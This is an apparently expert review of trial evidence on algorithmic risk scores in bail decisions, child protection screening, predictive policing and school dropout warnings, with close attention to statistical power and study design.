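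*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) lists several other changes the county made before or during the trial. The county held first hearings sooner after arrest, tested people for drugs less often, made text reminders more widely available and issued more citations instead of arrests. Any of these could have changed the rate of missed hearings or new arrests. The trial could still isolate the tool's effect because randomization meant the changes affected cases with and without the tool equally.

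Until the end of 2019, a judicial officer called a commissioner saw the PSA printout in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The prosecutor and defense lawyer saw it in those hearings too, so the trial's results also include any effect it had on their arguments. The researchers then followed each case for two years.

In the first year's data, the PSA printout changed who had to post cash bail but left the number of people who had to post it almost the same. Imai and colleagues counted 943 people whose hearings did not include the printout and 948 whose hearings did, and exactly 705 people in each group received a signature bond. The commissioner agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% of cases with it.

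Despite those changes, the rate of wrong decisions was the same with and without the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Bail amounts did vary less when the commissioner had the printout, much as the Philadelphia grid had made judges more consistent forty years earlier.

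*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, in which the commissioners' decisions moved modestly toward the tool's recommendations. Its example is defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity.

| Decision at a score of 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
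| Signature bond | 58% | 45% | −13 points |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% | +11 points |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% | +2 points |

Most of the defendants who lost a signature bond therefore faced a fairly small bail. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so they had to deposit the full amount to get out. But the type of bail alone does not determine who stays in jail. Some people pay their bail at once, while others with a signature bond remain in custody because immigration officials or another court want them held. This may help explain why the tool had no detectable effect on how many days people spent in jail.

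The PSA also had no detectable effect on any other outcome the trial measured after the hearing. Across all cases, 28% of defendants had new criminal activity when the commissioner had the PSA and 27% when the commissioner did not. The results were similar for violent crime, missed court dates and racial fairness. In the first year's data, new criminal activity was slightly less common with the tool (27.3%) than without it (28.0%), a reversal one would expect if the differences were mostly due to chance.

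### Two explanations for the result

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons but stress that neither is certain. The first is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least one day out of jail before their cases ended, rates of missed court and new crimes rose only modestly as scores rose.

The tool's accuracy varies from place to place. In Fulton County, Georgia, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) reports AUCs of 0.62 for missed court appearances and 0.65 for new arrests. For Pierce County, Washington, APPR's *PSA Research* gives 0.61 for new arrests, 0.66 for new violent arrests and a lower figure for missed court appearances. These AUCs are modest but clearly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

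The Dane County comparison may also make the PSA look worse than it was. A defendant with a high score who spent most of the period in jail and one day at home would count as released, but would have had little time to miss a hearing. If many high scorers were in that position, their rates of missed hearings would look artificially low.

The second explanation is that bail itself made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimated that about 5% of people "respond" to bail, meaning that they would miss court or commit a crime if given a signature bond but not if given, for example, a small cash bail. By this estimate, the other 95% would do the same thing whatever the commissioner decided.

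The 5% estimate is less certain than the comparison of rearrest rates, because the trial randomized the printout but not bail. Defendants who had to post bail differed from those who did not, sometimes in ways the researchers couldn't see, such as what a defense lawyer said about a client's job or family. The estimate depends on how well the method adjusts for those differences.

Each explanation suggests a different response from the county. If the scores were the problem, a better model might help, and a local validation study could have revealed the weakness without a trial. If bail was the problem, even a perfect forecast would not help a commissioner much, because the main choice is between a signature and a $500 deposit, which rarely changes what the person does. Text reminders, or another effective measure, would help the county more than a new score.

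If bail has little influence on behavior, commissioners' use of it can't have hidden much of the difference in risk between high and low scorers. The similar rates of missed court across scores would then be somewhat stronger evidence that the PSA was ranking people badly.

### How small an effect the trial could have detected

The summary of the final report concludes that the PSA "simply had no effect." The data don't support so strong a claim, because a null result can also mean that the effect was too small for the study to detect.

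Suppose that the tool changed 13% of decisions, as it did for defendants with a score of 5, and that 5% of people respond to bail. The change in new criminal activity would be:

0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0065, or 0.65 percentage points

With a base rate of 27%, the formula for sample size gives:

15.7 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 0.0065² ≈ 73,000 cases per group

The first year of the trial included 2,262 arrests, or about 1,130 per group. At that rate, Dane County would have needed to run the trial for about 65 years.

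Even this estimate is optimistic, because the 13-point change applied only to people with a score of 5. Across all cases in the first year, agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points. That would imply an effect of about 0.28 points, and a trial would need about 395,000 cases per group to detect it. With the tool, courts also required bail from more high scorers and released more low scorers on a signature. If the first change prevented a few crimes, the second may have allowed a few others, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the total.

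The trial can still rule out a large benefit. If arrests continued at the first year's rate, the trial included about 5,650 cases, or 2,800 per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3.3 percentage points. Given its result, the true effect on new criminal activity was probably between a decrease of 1.3 points and an increase of 3.3 points.

That is enough to rule out an improvement close to the one in the New York bail simulation. A 24.7% reduction in Dane County would have lowered a rate of 27% by almost 7 points, which the trial would almost certainly have detected. New York's model was different, and the simulation assumed that judges would always follow it, but a county that adopted the PSA expecting gains that large would not have seen them.

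The result applies to a particular tool, decision framework and set of commissioners, in hearings where the commissioners saw the printout half the time. Raji and Liu warn that people may respond differently to a score that comes with every case. Other counties would therefore learn more from a second trial than from arguing about the first, though these limits are no reason to assume that the PSA would have done better elsewhere.

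### A larger trial in Utah

The Dane County researchers had planned several such trials. Iowa ended its two trials early, although Sostaric (2018) reported that each PSA study needed four years of data. Results from Utah appeared in June 2026 in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 9,855 first arrests from four counties.

Utah's judges make the first release decision at a computer, without a hearing. They read the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and whatever criminal history they choose to look up. In a randomly chosen half of cases, they also saw the PSA. The researchers randomized by person rather than by case, so that someone arrested several times would always be in the same group. The trial left out some people with records from other states because Utah's software could not read those records.

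Comparing Utah with the first year in Dane County shows how much a tool's effect depends on what judges were already doing.

| | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge releases without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge agrees with the tool | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

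The PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two-thirds of defendants in both Dane County and Utah. That was stricter than Dane County's commissioners and far more lenient than Utah's judges. The PSA raised agreement between its recommendations and officials' decisions by about 6 percentage points in both places, but it noticeably increased the share of people released without cash bail only in Utah. That share rose by 5.3 points, which is much too large an increase to be due to chance. Utah judges who had the PSA still required cash bail in 72% of the cases where it recommended release without it.

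The PSA did not clearly affect rearrests in Utah. The paper reports two-year rearrest rates for each combination of recommendation and decision. Their average, weighted by the number of cases, is about 16.3% without the PSA and 17.1% with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

These results don't show that the additional releases were harmless. The true effect on rearrests could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 2.3. Only about 5.3% of people went from cash bail to release because of the tool, so a rise of 2.3 points would mean that more than four in ten of them were rearrested when they otherwise wouldn't have been. That seems very unlikely, especially if the 5% estimate from Dane County is roughly right, but the overall rates can't rule it out. When a tool changes few decisions, a trial can find no overall difference and still provide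 little evidence about the people affected by those changes.

Imai and colleagues used the trial to study a different question, which is how to judge a decision that has downsides of its own. They divide defendants into four types. Some would avoid rearrest whether or not they had to post bail, and some would be rearrested either way. Bail would stop a third type from committing a crime and would push a fourth type into committing one, for instance because they lost a job while in jail. A risk score can't distinguish the third type from people who would be rearrested either way.

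They then compared decisions made with and without the PSA to see which were better overall, under different assumptions about how harmful it is to require bail. The more harm they assigned to cash bail itself, the wider the range of assumptions under which decisions with the PSA were better, mostly because the tool made Utah's judges more lenient. The analysis assumes that the researchers could account for everything that influenced the judges. That is easier to accept in Utah than in Dane County, because there was no hearing and the researchers had the same files as the judges.

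This trial gives no reason to adopt the PSA if reducing rearrests is the only goal. But someone who thinks too many people have to pay for their release before trial could reasonably count Utah's result as a success, since about one defendant in twenty avoided cash bail and any increase in crime was too small to detect. They would have much less reason to introduce the tool in Dane County, where three-quarters of defendants were already released on a signature.

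## Evidence from child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in a Colorado child protection agency. Staff who saw a risk score investigated about the same share of families as staff who didn't, and no more of the families with high scores, yet the children in their cases later made fewer hospital visits for injuries. This is probably the clearest benefit found in a randomized trial of a risk tool outside medicine. By contrast, judges who saw the PSA changed some of their decisions, but researchers detected no effect on crime.

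### How the Colorado trial worked

When someone reports a child to the agency's hotline, a team of about six social workers usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator. The team discusses each report for about 20 minutes and sends an investigator in about 30% of cases. Many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the agency will move the child into foster care within two years. That chance is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The AUC is 0.76. The score is based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and doesn't take the new allegation into account, so it can't determine on its own whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no record, and prohibits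 one when the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect, however long the family's record is.

Foster care placement is an indirect measure of harm, because it depends on the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills instead measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which the developers had not used to build the tool.

From November 2020 to March 2022, the software showed the scores for a random set of families and hid them for the rest. Families reported again stayed in the same group. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When a score was available, teams wrote it in their notes 73% of the time, so they consulted it at least that often.

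Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with about 16 in the control group. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergencies and exposure to drugs, into a "harm index", which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the tool group. The total number of hospital visits barely differed between the groups, so families in the tool group had apparently not stopped taking their children to hospital.

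### Why a score might help people who don't follow it

Grimon and Mills propose that the tool helped because the score summarized a long family history, which let teams focus more on the new allegation. They don't attribute the benefit to the tool's accuracy because teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores.

Several findings fit this account. Among children whom teams chose not to investigate, those in the tool group later suffered less harm, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognizing safe families. Investigators, who did not normally see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children sent to them from the tool group and 6% of those from the other group. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

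The evidence that discussions changed is weaker. Teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody, and used timing words such as "prior" and "new", each about 4 percentage points more often. Grimon and Mills also trained a model to guess from the topics in a team's notes whether the score had been available. Its AUC was about 0.55, only slightly better than guessing.

The size of the benefit is also hard to explain. Suppose the score led teams to investigate a different 5% of children, and that the children they no longer investigated came to no harm. To prevent 3.4 injury visits per 100 children overall, the investigations would have to prevent about 0.7 visits per newly chosen child, more than four times the number an average child had. This could happen only if the teams found children who would otherwise have been hurt repeatedly and the investigations protected them.

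The tool cut the share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index by about two-thirds. But 1% of this sample is only about 47 children, so the average depends heavily on which group a few dozen children happened to be in. When Grimon and Mills counted whether a child had each kind of visit rather than how many, the fall in the index was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

They also asked whether the agency should have followed the score more closely. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 with it. The teams were already identifying most of the high-scoring children who were in danger, so requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would probably have added little. Basing every decision on the score alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income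 families than staff made without the tool.

### Why the estimate fell from 29% to 21%

The fall in injury visits has a p-value of 0.068, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 44% fall to a 2% rise. The harm index has a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

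Researchers can make such results look stronger than they are by choosing among many outcomes after seeing the data. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, gives some protection against this. The original 2020 plan included hospital visits for injuries and emergencies, and the researchers added detail in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the hospital records. However, Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they had not specified how they would combine the outcomes. Most of the other combinations they tried gave similar results, with p-values between about 0.05 and 0.10.

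A draft from January 2025 reported a 29% fall in injury visits. The February 2026 version reports 21%.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the main hospital analysis | 3,431 | 4,681 |
| When they entered the trial | First year only | Any time |
| Kinds of visit in the harm index | 5 | 6 |
| Change in harm index (standard deviations) | −0.061 | −0.050 |
| Change in injury visits per 100 children | −6.0 | −3.4 |
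| p-value for injury visits | About 0.01 | 0.068 |

The newer estimate deserves more trust because the original plan didn't mention limiting the hospital analysis to the first year. The overall estimate dropped so far that, if nothing else in the calculation changed, the 1,250 added children must have had no fall in injuries on average. Grimon and Mills also found no effect in the last quarter of children to enter the trial.

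The paper suggests two reasons. These children had less time to visit a hospital before the records ended, and the agency began showing everyone's scores when the trial finished, which made the two groups more alike. The tool may also have become less useful as its novelty wore off, much as Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

Mistakes in the random assignment add some doubt. The software overwrote the original group assignments of 238 children, and the researchers excluded these children. Another 80 moved from the control group to the tool group during the trial, mostly because their households had merged with others. Under the least favorable assumption about the children who switched, the p-value for the harm index rises to 0.10.

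Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at Auckland University of Technology built the tool and also handled the random assignment. The AEA RCT Registry entry listed an investigator from that university, but a later update removed the listing. Grimon and Mills work elsewhere, and the hospital records came from the state's hospital association, so the developers had little opportunity to influence the main outcome. An independent team should still run the next trial.

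### Whether the tool reduced racial gaps

Many objections to these tools concern race, and Oregon stopped using one because of such concerns. The 2025 draft reported that the Colorado tool roughly halved gaps in harm between groups. The newer estimates are also large, but none is statistically significant.

| Group with more harm | Children in group | Estimated reduction in gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
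| Black children | 170 | 62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 816 | 82% | 0.16 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 80% | 0.10 |
| Children in families receiving food assistance | 2,977 | 55% | 0.17 |

About 4% of the sample was recorded as Black, and the agency had no record of race for 29%. Without the tool, teams were 19 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children with the same score. The tool appeared to shrink this gap sharply among children with below-average scores, but that result depends on dividing the 170 Black children by score and by whether teams could see it. When Grimon and Mills used the full range of scores, as they had planned, the change was not statistically significant.

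### Allegheny County and a second Colorado trial

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is a better place to study race because more than half of its reports involve a Black child. In August 2016 it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which also scores families from 1 to 20 by the risk of removal. It goes further than Colorado's tool by making investigation the default when a family scores above 17 and has a child aged 16 or under. A supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

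Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared reports about Black and white children before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than those about white children. The tool reduced that gap by 31% overall and by 48% among reports with similar scores.

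They also found that the racial gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%. To check whether this was part of a wider trend, they used reports of abuse that state law always required the county to investigate. The tool could not affect the decision to investigate those reports, so any change in their racial gap must have had another cause. Subtracting that change gave a similar result, but the county had deleted the older records for this group, so they could check for earlier trends only over a short period before the launch.

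This is reasonably good evidence that the tool narrowed racial gaps in the agency's decisions, but weaker evidence about whether children were safer. White children can't serve as a comparison group for that question, because the tool affected decisions about them too. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that staff made fewer mistakes about children of both races, but the study identified mistakes by whether the agency later removed the child. Two of the three researchers had built the tool under contract to the county.

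An earlier 2019 evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince mostly compared results before and after the launch. According to Grimon and Mills, it too found smaller racial gaps in the agency's interventions, with less clear results for children's welfare.

Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. They randomized teams by the day, so teams might see a family's score after one report but not after another. This design can test whether seeing a score changes a team's immediate decision, but it makes lasting effects on a child hard to measure and has less statistical power than randomizing families. The trial didn't use outside health records, so it can't confirm the fall in injuries.

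### Effects that fade or vary between places

In another large county in the western US, because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study a tool launched in December 2021. They concluded that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some others to a less intrusive assessment. It had no such effect on high-risk families. The effects faded even as staff consulted the tool more often.

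After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but this comparison is weakened because the two received somewhat different cases. Difference-in-differences could have accounted for any earlier gap, but unreliable timestamps prevented the researchers from separating morning and afternoon meetings before the launch, a problem Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge. They also had no hospital records, and Vaithianathan had led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial.

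Eiermann's 121-county study covers tools that staff use later, while investigating a family. It matched more than a million investigations from before and after the tools' adoption. Confirmed findings of maltreatment fell by about 1% overall; they fell among Black, Hispanic and low-risk children but rose among high-risk children. The tools did not reduce the chance that the agency would confirm maltreatment of the same child again. This repeat rate is the study's closest measure of child safety, although it too depends on the agency's judgment.

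None of these studies measured injuries, so they don't contradict the fall in injuries in Colorado. But they give reasons to doubt that every county would get the same benefit, or that it would last.

### What a replication would need

If the tool lowers the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations, a trial as precise as the one in Colorado would find a statistically significant effect about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 9,000 children. Detecting a 21% fall in injury visits would require about 11,000 children, and detecting a fall half as large would require about 45,000. The Colorado county had 4,681 usable cases in 17 months, so a replication would need several counties.

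Even a small effect would be worth detecting. The tool cost about $250,000 to develop and $15,000 a year to maintain. Grimon and Mills use an estimate that each maltreated child costs the public at least $62,500, so preventing five cases would cover development and two years of maintenance.

The researchers should publish the exact formula for the harm index before the trial begins, and someone other than the developers should control the random assignment. The trial should include some counties with many Black families. The agencies should keep hiding the control group's scores until the last hospital records have been collected, so that a weaker effect among late entrants would be easier to interpret.

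A third group could show whether the score itself matters. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score reminded teams to think about a family's history. They planned to include a group that would see the reasons behind a score but not the score, and dropped it because a partner organization in the trial considered it impractical. A new trial could give some teams a short summary of the family's history with no prediction. If those teams' decisions protected children as well as the decisions of teams that saw scores, an agency could get the same benefit without scoring anyone.

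## Evidence from policing and schools

In Colorado, child protection teams saw a family's score when deciding whether to send an investigator, but police officers and teachers often receive a prediction that isn't tied to a decision. A map marks a block where a burglary is likely, or a dashboard marks a student who may drop out, and staff have to work out what to do. They may already know about the risk, do little in response, or respond in a way that doesn't help.

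### Two trials of crime forecasts

Police have long sent extra patrols to hot spots, small areas where crimes cluster. Predictive policing software tries to forecast where the next crimes will happen. A trial of the forecasts has to compare them with ordinary crime maps, because extra patrols may reduce crime no matter how police choose the locations.

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran such a trial in 2012 with a grant from the National Institute of Justice. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of RAND, a research institute, assessed it in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The department grouped six police districts by crime level and randomly chose three to use crime forecasts. Each month, a statistical model estimated the chance of at least one property crime for each 400-foot square in those districts, and a map highlighted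 squares with a chance of 40% or more. Officers worked overtime in those squares. In the other three districts, they worked overtime where property crimes had recently clustered.

Over seven months, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district with the forecasts and 24 without them, from about 340 per district in the same months a year earlier. The difference of 16 could easily be due to chance. Judging by its standard error, the true effect was plausibly anywhere from about 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more. RAND calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect the change reliably.

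The department reported that the highlighted squares contained more than half of later property crimes, so the forecasts were fairly accurate. But the squares hardly changed from month to month, and officers who looked at new maps during RAND's ride-alongs said they already knew where the hot spots were.

The police response was also weak. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on a strategy, but never did. One command, which covered two of the districts, looked for people with serious criminal records and questioned neighbors after burglaries. The other concentrated on drugs and truancy, and its officers also had to answer ordinary calls. Overtime across the three districts fell from about 1,300 hours in July to 410 in September, as officers went on leave, fell ill or lost interest.

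In the first four months, crime fell 35% in the two districts under the more active command, compared with their matched districts. This is weak evidence that forecasts work when police put in enough effort, because RAND found the pattern only by dividing the data by month and command, and the two groups of districts had diverged as much at times in earlier years. The gap was also widest in September, when overtime in the more active command's districts had dropped from about 880 hours a month to about 360.

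Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) reported a more favorable result from Los Angeles in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. George Mohler and another team member had founded PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, and three others sat on its board.

Their algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It estimates the rate of crime in each 150-meter box as:

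Rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the box's long-run rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. Suppose a box normally has one crime every 100 days, so μ is 0.01 a day, and that θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.2. Right after a burglary, the estimated rate triples to 0.03. A week later it is about 0.015.

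The trial covered 510 days of policing in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked boxes on a map for patrol, usually 20 for each 12-hour shift. Officers received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. They were told to spend any spare time in the boxes and use their own judgment once there.

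The algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts. In the Southwest division, its boxes contained 4.7% of crimes on days when officers used the analyst's map, while the analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on days when officers used the algorithm's. In a test without patrols in Kent, England, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes in one area and 6.8% in another, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analysts' boxes.

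### Why Los Angeles looked better than Shreveport

The best-known result from Los Angeles is that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues estimated this from how a division's daily crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing algorithm days with analyst days. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58, compared with no patrols in the boxes.

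The trial randomized which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had spare time, and they had more of it on days with little crime. More patrol time could therefore coincide with less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing.

The pattern was about half as strong on analyst days. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, calls the algorithm's advantage over analysts statistically significant, but the paper reports no test of that difference. The gap between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

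Mohler and colleagues' crime counts allow a simpler comparison that relies only on the random choice of map.

| Division | Algorithm days | Crimes per day | Analyst days | Crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 5.6 | 62 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 8.7 | 82 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 117 | 8.4 | 117 | 8.0 |

The Southwest figures are approximate because the counts leave out some shifts. Across all three divisions, crimes averaged 7.8 a day with the algorithm's map and 7.7 with the analysts'. This doesn't show that the maps were equally good, because a trial of this length could reliably detect only a difference of about 9% or more, even if daily crime varied no more than chance alone would produce.

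The size of the claimed effect is another reason for caution. If patrols had prevented every crime in the algorithm's Southwest boxes and none elsewhere, they would have reduced the division's crime by 4.7%. A 7.4% reduction in the division would require patrols to deter crime outside the boxes too. Mohler and colleagues suggest that this can happen, because an offender who sees a police car may avoid committing crimes for hours.

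The two trials' results differ less than their summaries suggest. Neither trial found a clear difference in crime between patrols guided by forecasts and those guided by ordinary methods. The Los Angeles trial had a favorable headline result because its researchers also analyzed patrol time, which they had not randomized.

The trials also differed in how they were run. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) suggests that study design, forecast accuracy or the police response could explain the contrast in results. The Los Angeles trial updated its forecasts daily and used the same officers, with the same instructions, for both maps. Its algorithm also gave officers new information, since only about 9% of boxes in Southwest matched the analyst's. In Shreveport, it was unclear how much the forecasts changed where officers went. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood recommended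 that future trials check this, according to a summary by the National Institute of Justice (NIJ).

### Telling officers or giving them a car

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested what police should do with a crime forecast. The team, mostly university researchers with some police staff, had no financial stake in the software, HunchLab. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. For each eight-hour shift, the software picked three squares per district, each about the size of a city block. One group of districts told officers about the squares at the start of the shift. Two other groups also assigned a car to patrol the squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The fourth group had no access to the software.

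The table shows property crime in and around the squares over three months in 2015, compared with the districts that had no forecasts.

| Police response | Estimated difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Told officers at roll call | 11% more crime | 57% less to 175% more |
| Added an unmarked car | 13% more crime | 57% less to 184% more |
| Added a marked car | 31% less crime | 73% less to 78% more |

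The marked car is the most promising of the three, and a visible police car would plausibly deter thieves, but the result has a p-value of 0.21 and the range includes a large increase in crime. In a second phase aimed at violent crime, areas with marked cars had 24% more violence than areas without forecasts, but this was also based on very small numbers. CrimeSolutions rates the program "No Effects", which is too definite because the trial could have missed even a halving of property crime.

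The squares were so small that there was little crime to prevent. In the five districts without forecasts, the squares and surrounding blocks had only 68 property crimes in three months. If marked cars really prevented 31% of these, that would be about 21 crimes, or one per district every three weeks. Each would have taken about 170 hours of patrol to prevent.

Telling officers at roll call was the cheapest option and probably the easiest to ignore, because they still had their usual calls to answer. Ratcliffe and colleagues' observers rode only in the dedicated cars, so the trial can't show whether these officers ignored the information or acted on it without effect. It also can't show whether the forecasts mattered, because no district sent a dedicated car to places that officers had chosen themselves. A marked car might have done just as well on blocks picked from an old crime map.

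The software also had to select three squares in every district, even the quietest, and it varied its selections slightly because officers in another city had complained of boredom. Without these restrictions, it might have selected places where patrols could prevent more crime.

### A list of people with no plan for them

In 2013, Chicago's police department began using the Strategic Subjects List, which named people at high risk of gun violence. It later abandoned the list. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model used to create it. For each person, the model counted how many of the people arrested with them were later murdered, and how many had been arrested with someone who was later murdered. The department reviewed the scores, added its own intelligence and put 426 people on the list.

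The department would not choose people at random, so Saunders and colleagues at RAND built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with similar links to murder victims. They gave more weight to those who most resembled people on the list in age, arrest record and other respects. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size of about 273. Its average risk score was still lower than that of the people on the list, so they adjusted for that too.

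Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. After the list appeared, the city had about four fewer murders a month. But Saunders and colleagues found similar drops when they tested each of the six previous months as the start date, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

Three of the 426 people on the list were murdered within a year, in a city with 405 murders. That rate, about 0.7%, was more than 200 times the rate for residents with no criminal record, so by that measure the model predicted murder very well. But even if the police had protected everyone on the list perfectly, they would have prevented only about three murders, less than 1% of the city's total. A study of 426 people also had almost no chance of detecting an effect on deaths.

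The department gave its district commanders almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Nobody mentioned the list at 33 of the 48 presentations that the researchers observed at police management meetings. Most districts simply encouraged officers to contact the people on it. Officers seem to have done so, since people on the list were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded street contact. Staff did respond to the prediction in this case, but there was little reason to expect that a conversation with an officer would prevent a murder.

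People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this result is based on nine arrests. The police told Saunders and colleagues that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. That could raise arrests without any change in who was shooting, or it could mean police were solving more cases. The department's own intelligence may also have led it to pick people who were already more involved in violence, which the comparison could not fully correct for.

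The model had been designed to predict victims, not shooters. Its scores did not distinguish people in danger from those who posed a threat to others, and the two groups need very different help. A commander who received only a name and a score could not tell which response was appropriate.

### Early warnings in schools

A large majority of US school districts have adopted early warning systems, which flag students who may be in trouble, according to Education Week (2024). The best evidence in their favor comes from a randomized trial of the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), which is a procedure as well as a tool. School staff use attendance, suspensions, grades and credits to identify students at risk of not graduating on time, assign them support such as tutoring, and check their progress.

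*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen et al., 2017) reports the one-year results of a trial that randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states to adopt EWIMS or continue as usual. The trial included 35,888 students in grades 9 and 10, according to Evidence for ESSA, a database of education research. The American Institutes for Research, which developed EWIMS, also ran the trial.

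In schools with EWIMS, 10% of students were chronically absent (missing at least a tenth of the school year), compared with 14% in the other schools, and 21% failed at least one course, compared with 26%. These differences are sizable, especially since schools did not use the system to its full potential, as THE Journal's *Study* (2017) noted. However, Faria and colleagues found no detectable effect on suspensions, low grade averages or the share of students with too few credits to graduate on time.

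Absence and course failure are surrogate outcomes for graduation, which the trial could not measure in one year. They are still useful, since a student who fails fewer courses has less to make up. The trial also tested the whole procedure, so it can't show how much the flags contributed. A school might have done as well with a team that met regularly to discuss an ordinary attendance list. This limitation matters more to a principal buying only a dashboard than to one considering the whole procedure.

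A dashboard alone may do much less. Yusuf Canbolat, a researcher who studied an early warning system in a large urban district, found that it correctly identified students with severe attendance problems. But Education Week reported that attendance improved only among high-income students, so the problem was that schools didn't do enough to help the others. A phone call, for example, won't help a family without reliable transport, though it may be enough for one that hadn't noticed the absences.

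CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief from an Indiana University research center, concludes that schools may need outside help to reach disadvantaged students. Hedy Chang, a specialist in school attendance, told KQED that threatening families with fines doesn't work and that schools should help students build relationships with adults and classmates. She would still keep the dashboards because they show schools how large the problem is.

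A six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University had a more definite response and better results. Advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, according to Liu and colleagues. Like the EWIMS trial, this one tested the data and the help together, and it covered only one university.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin has used its Dropout Early Warning System statewide for years. It predicts whether middle school students will graduate from high school on time and labels each one low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Juan Perdomo and colleagues used nearly a decade of records to study the system's effect on graduation.

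One study used regression discontinuity to compare students whose predicted chances of graduating were almost the same but fell on opposite sides of the cutoff for a higher-risk label. If the students with the higher-risk label graduate more often, the label probably led someone to help them. The comparison can't measure benefits that students on both sides receive, such as a school paying more attention to dropout in general.

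The system ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. The higher-risk label may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. Liu and colleagues describe the effects as weak or null. Comparing graduation rates can't show whether schools did nothing with a label or tried something that failed.

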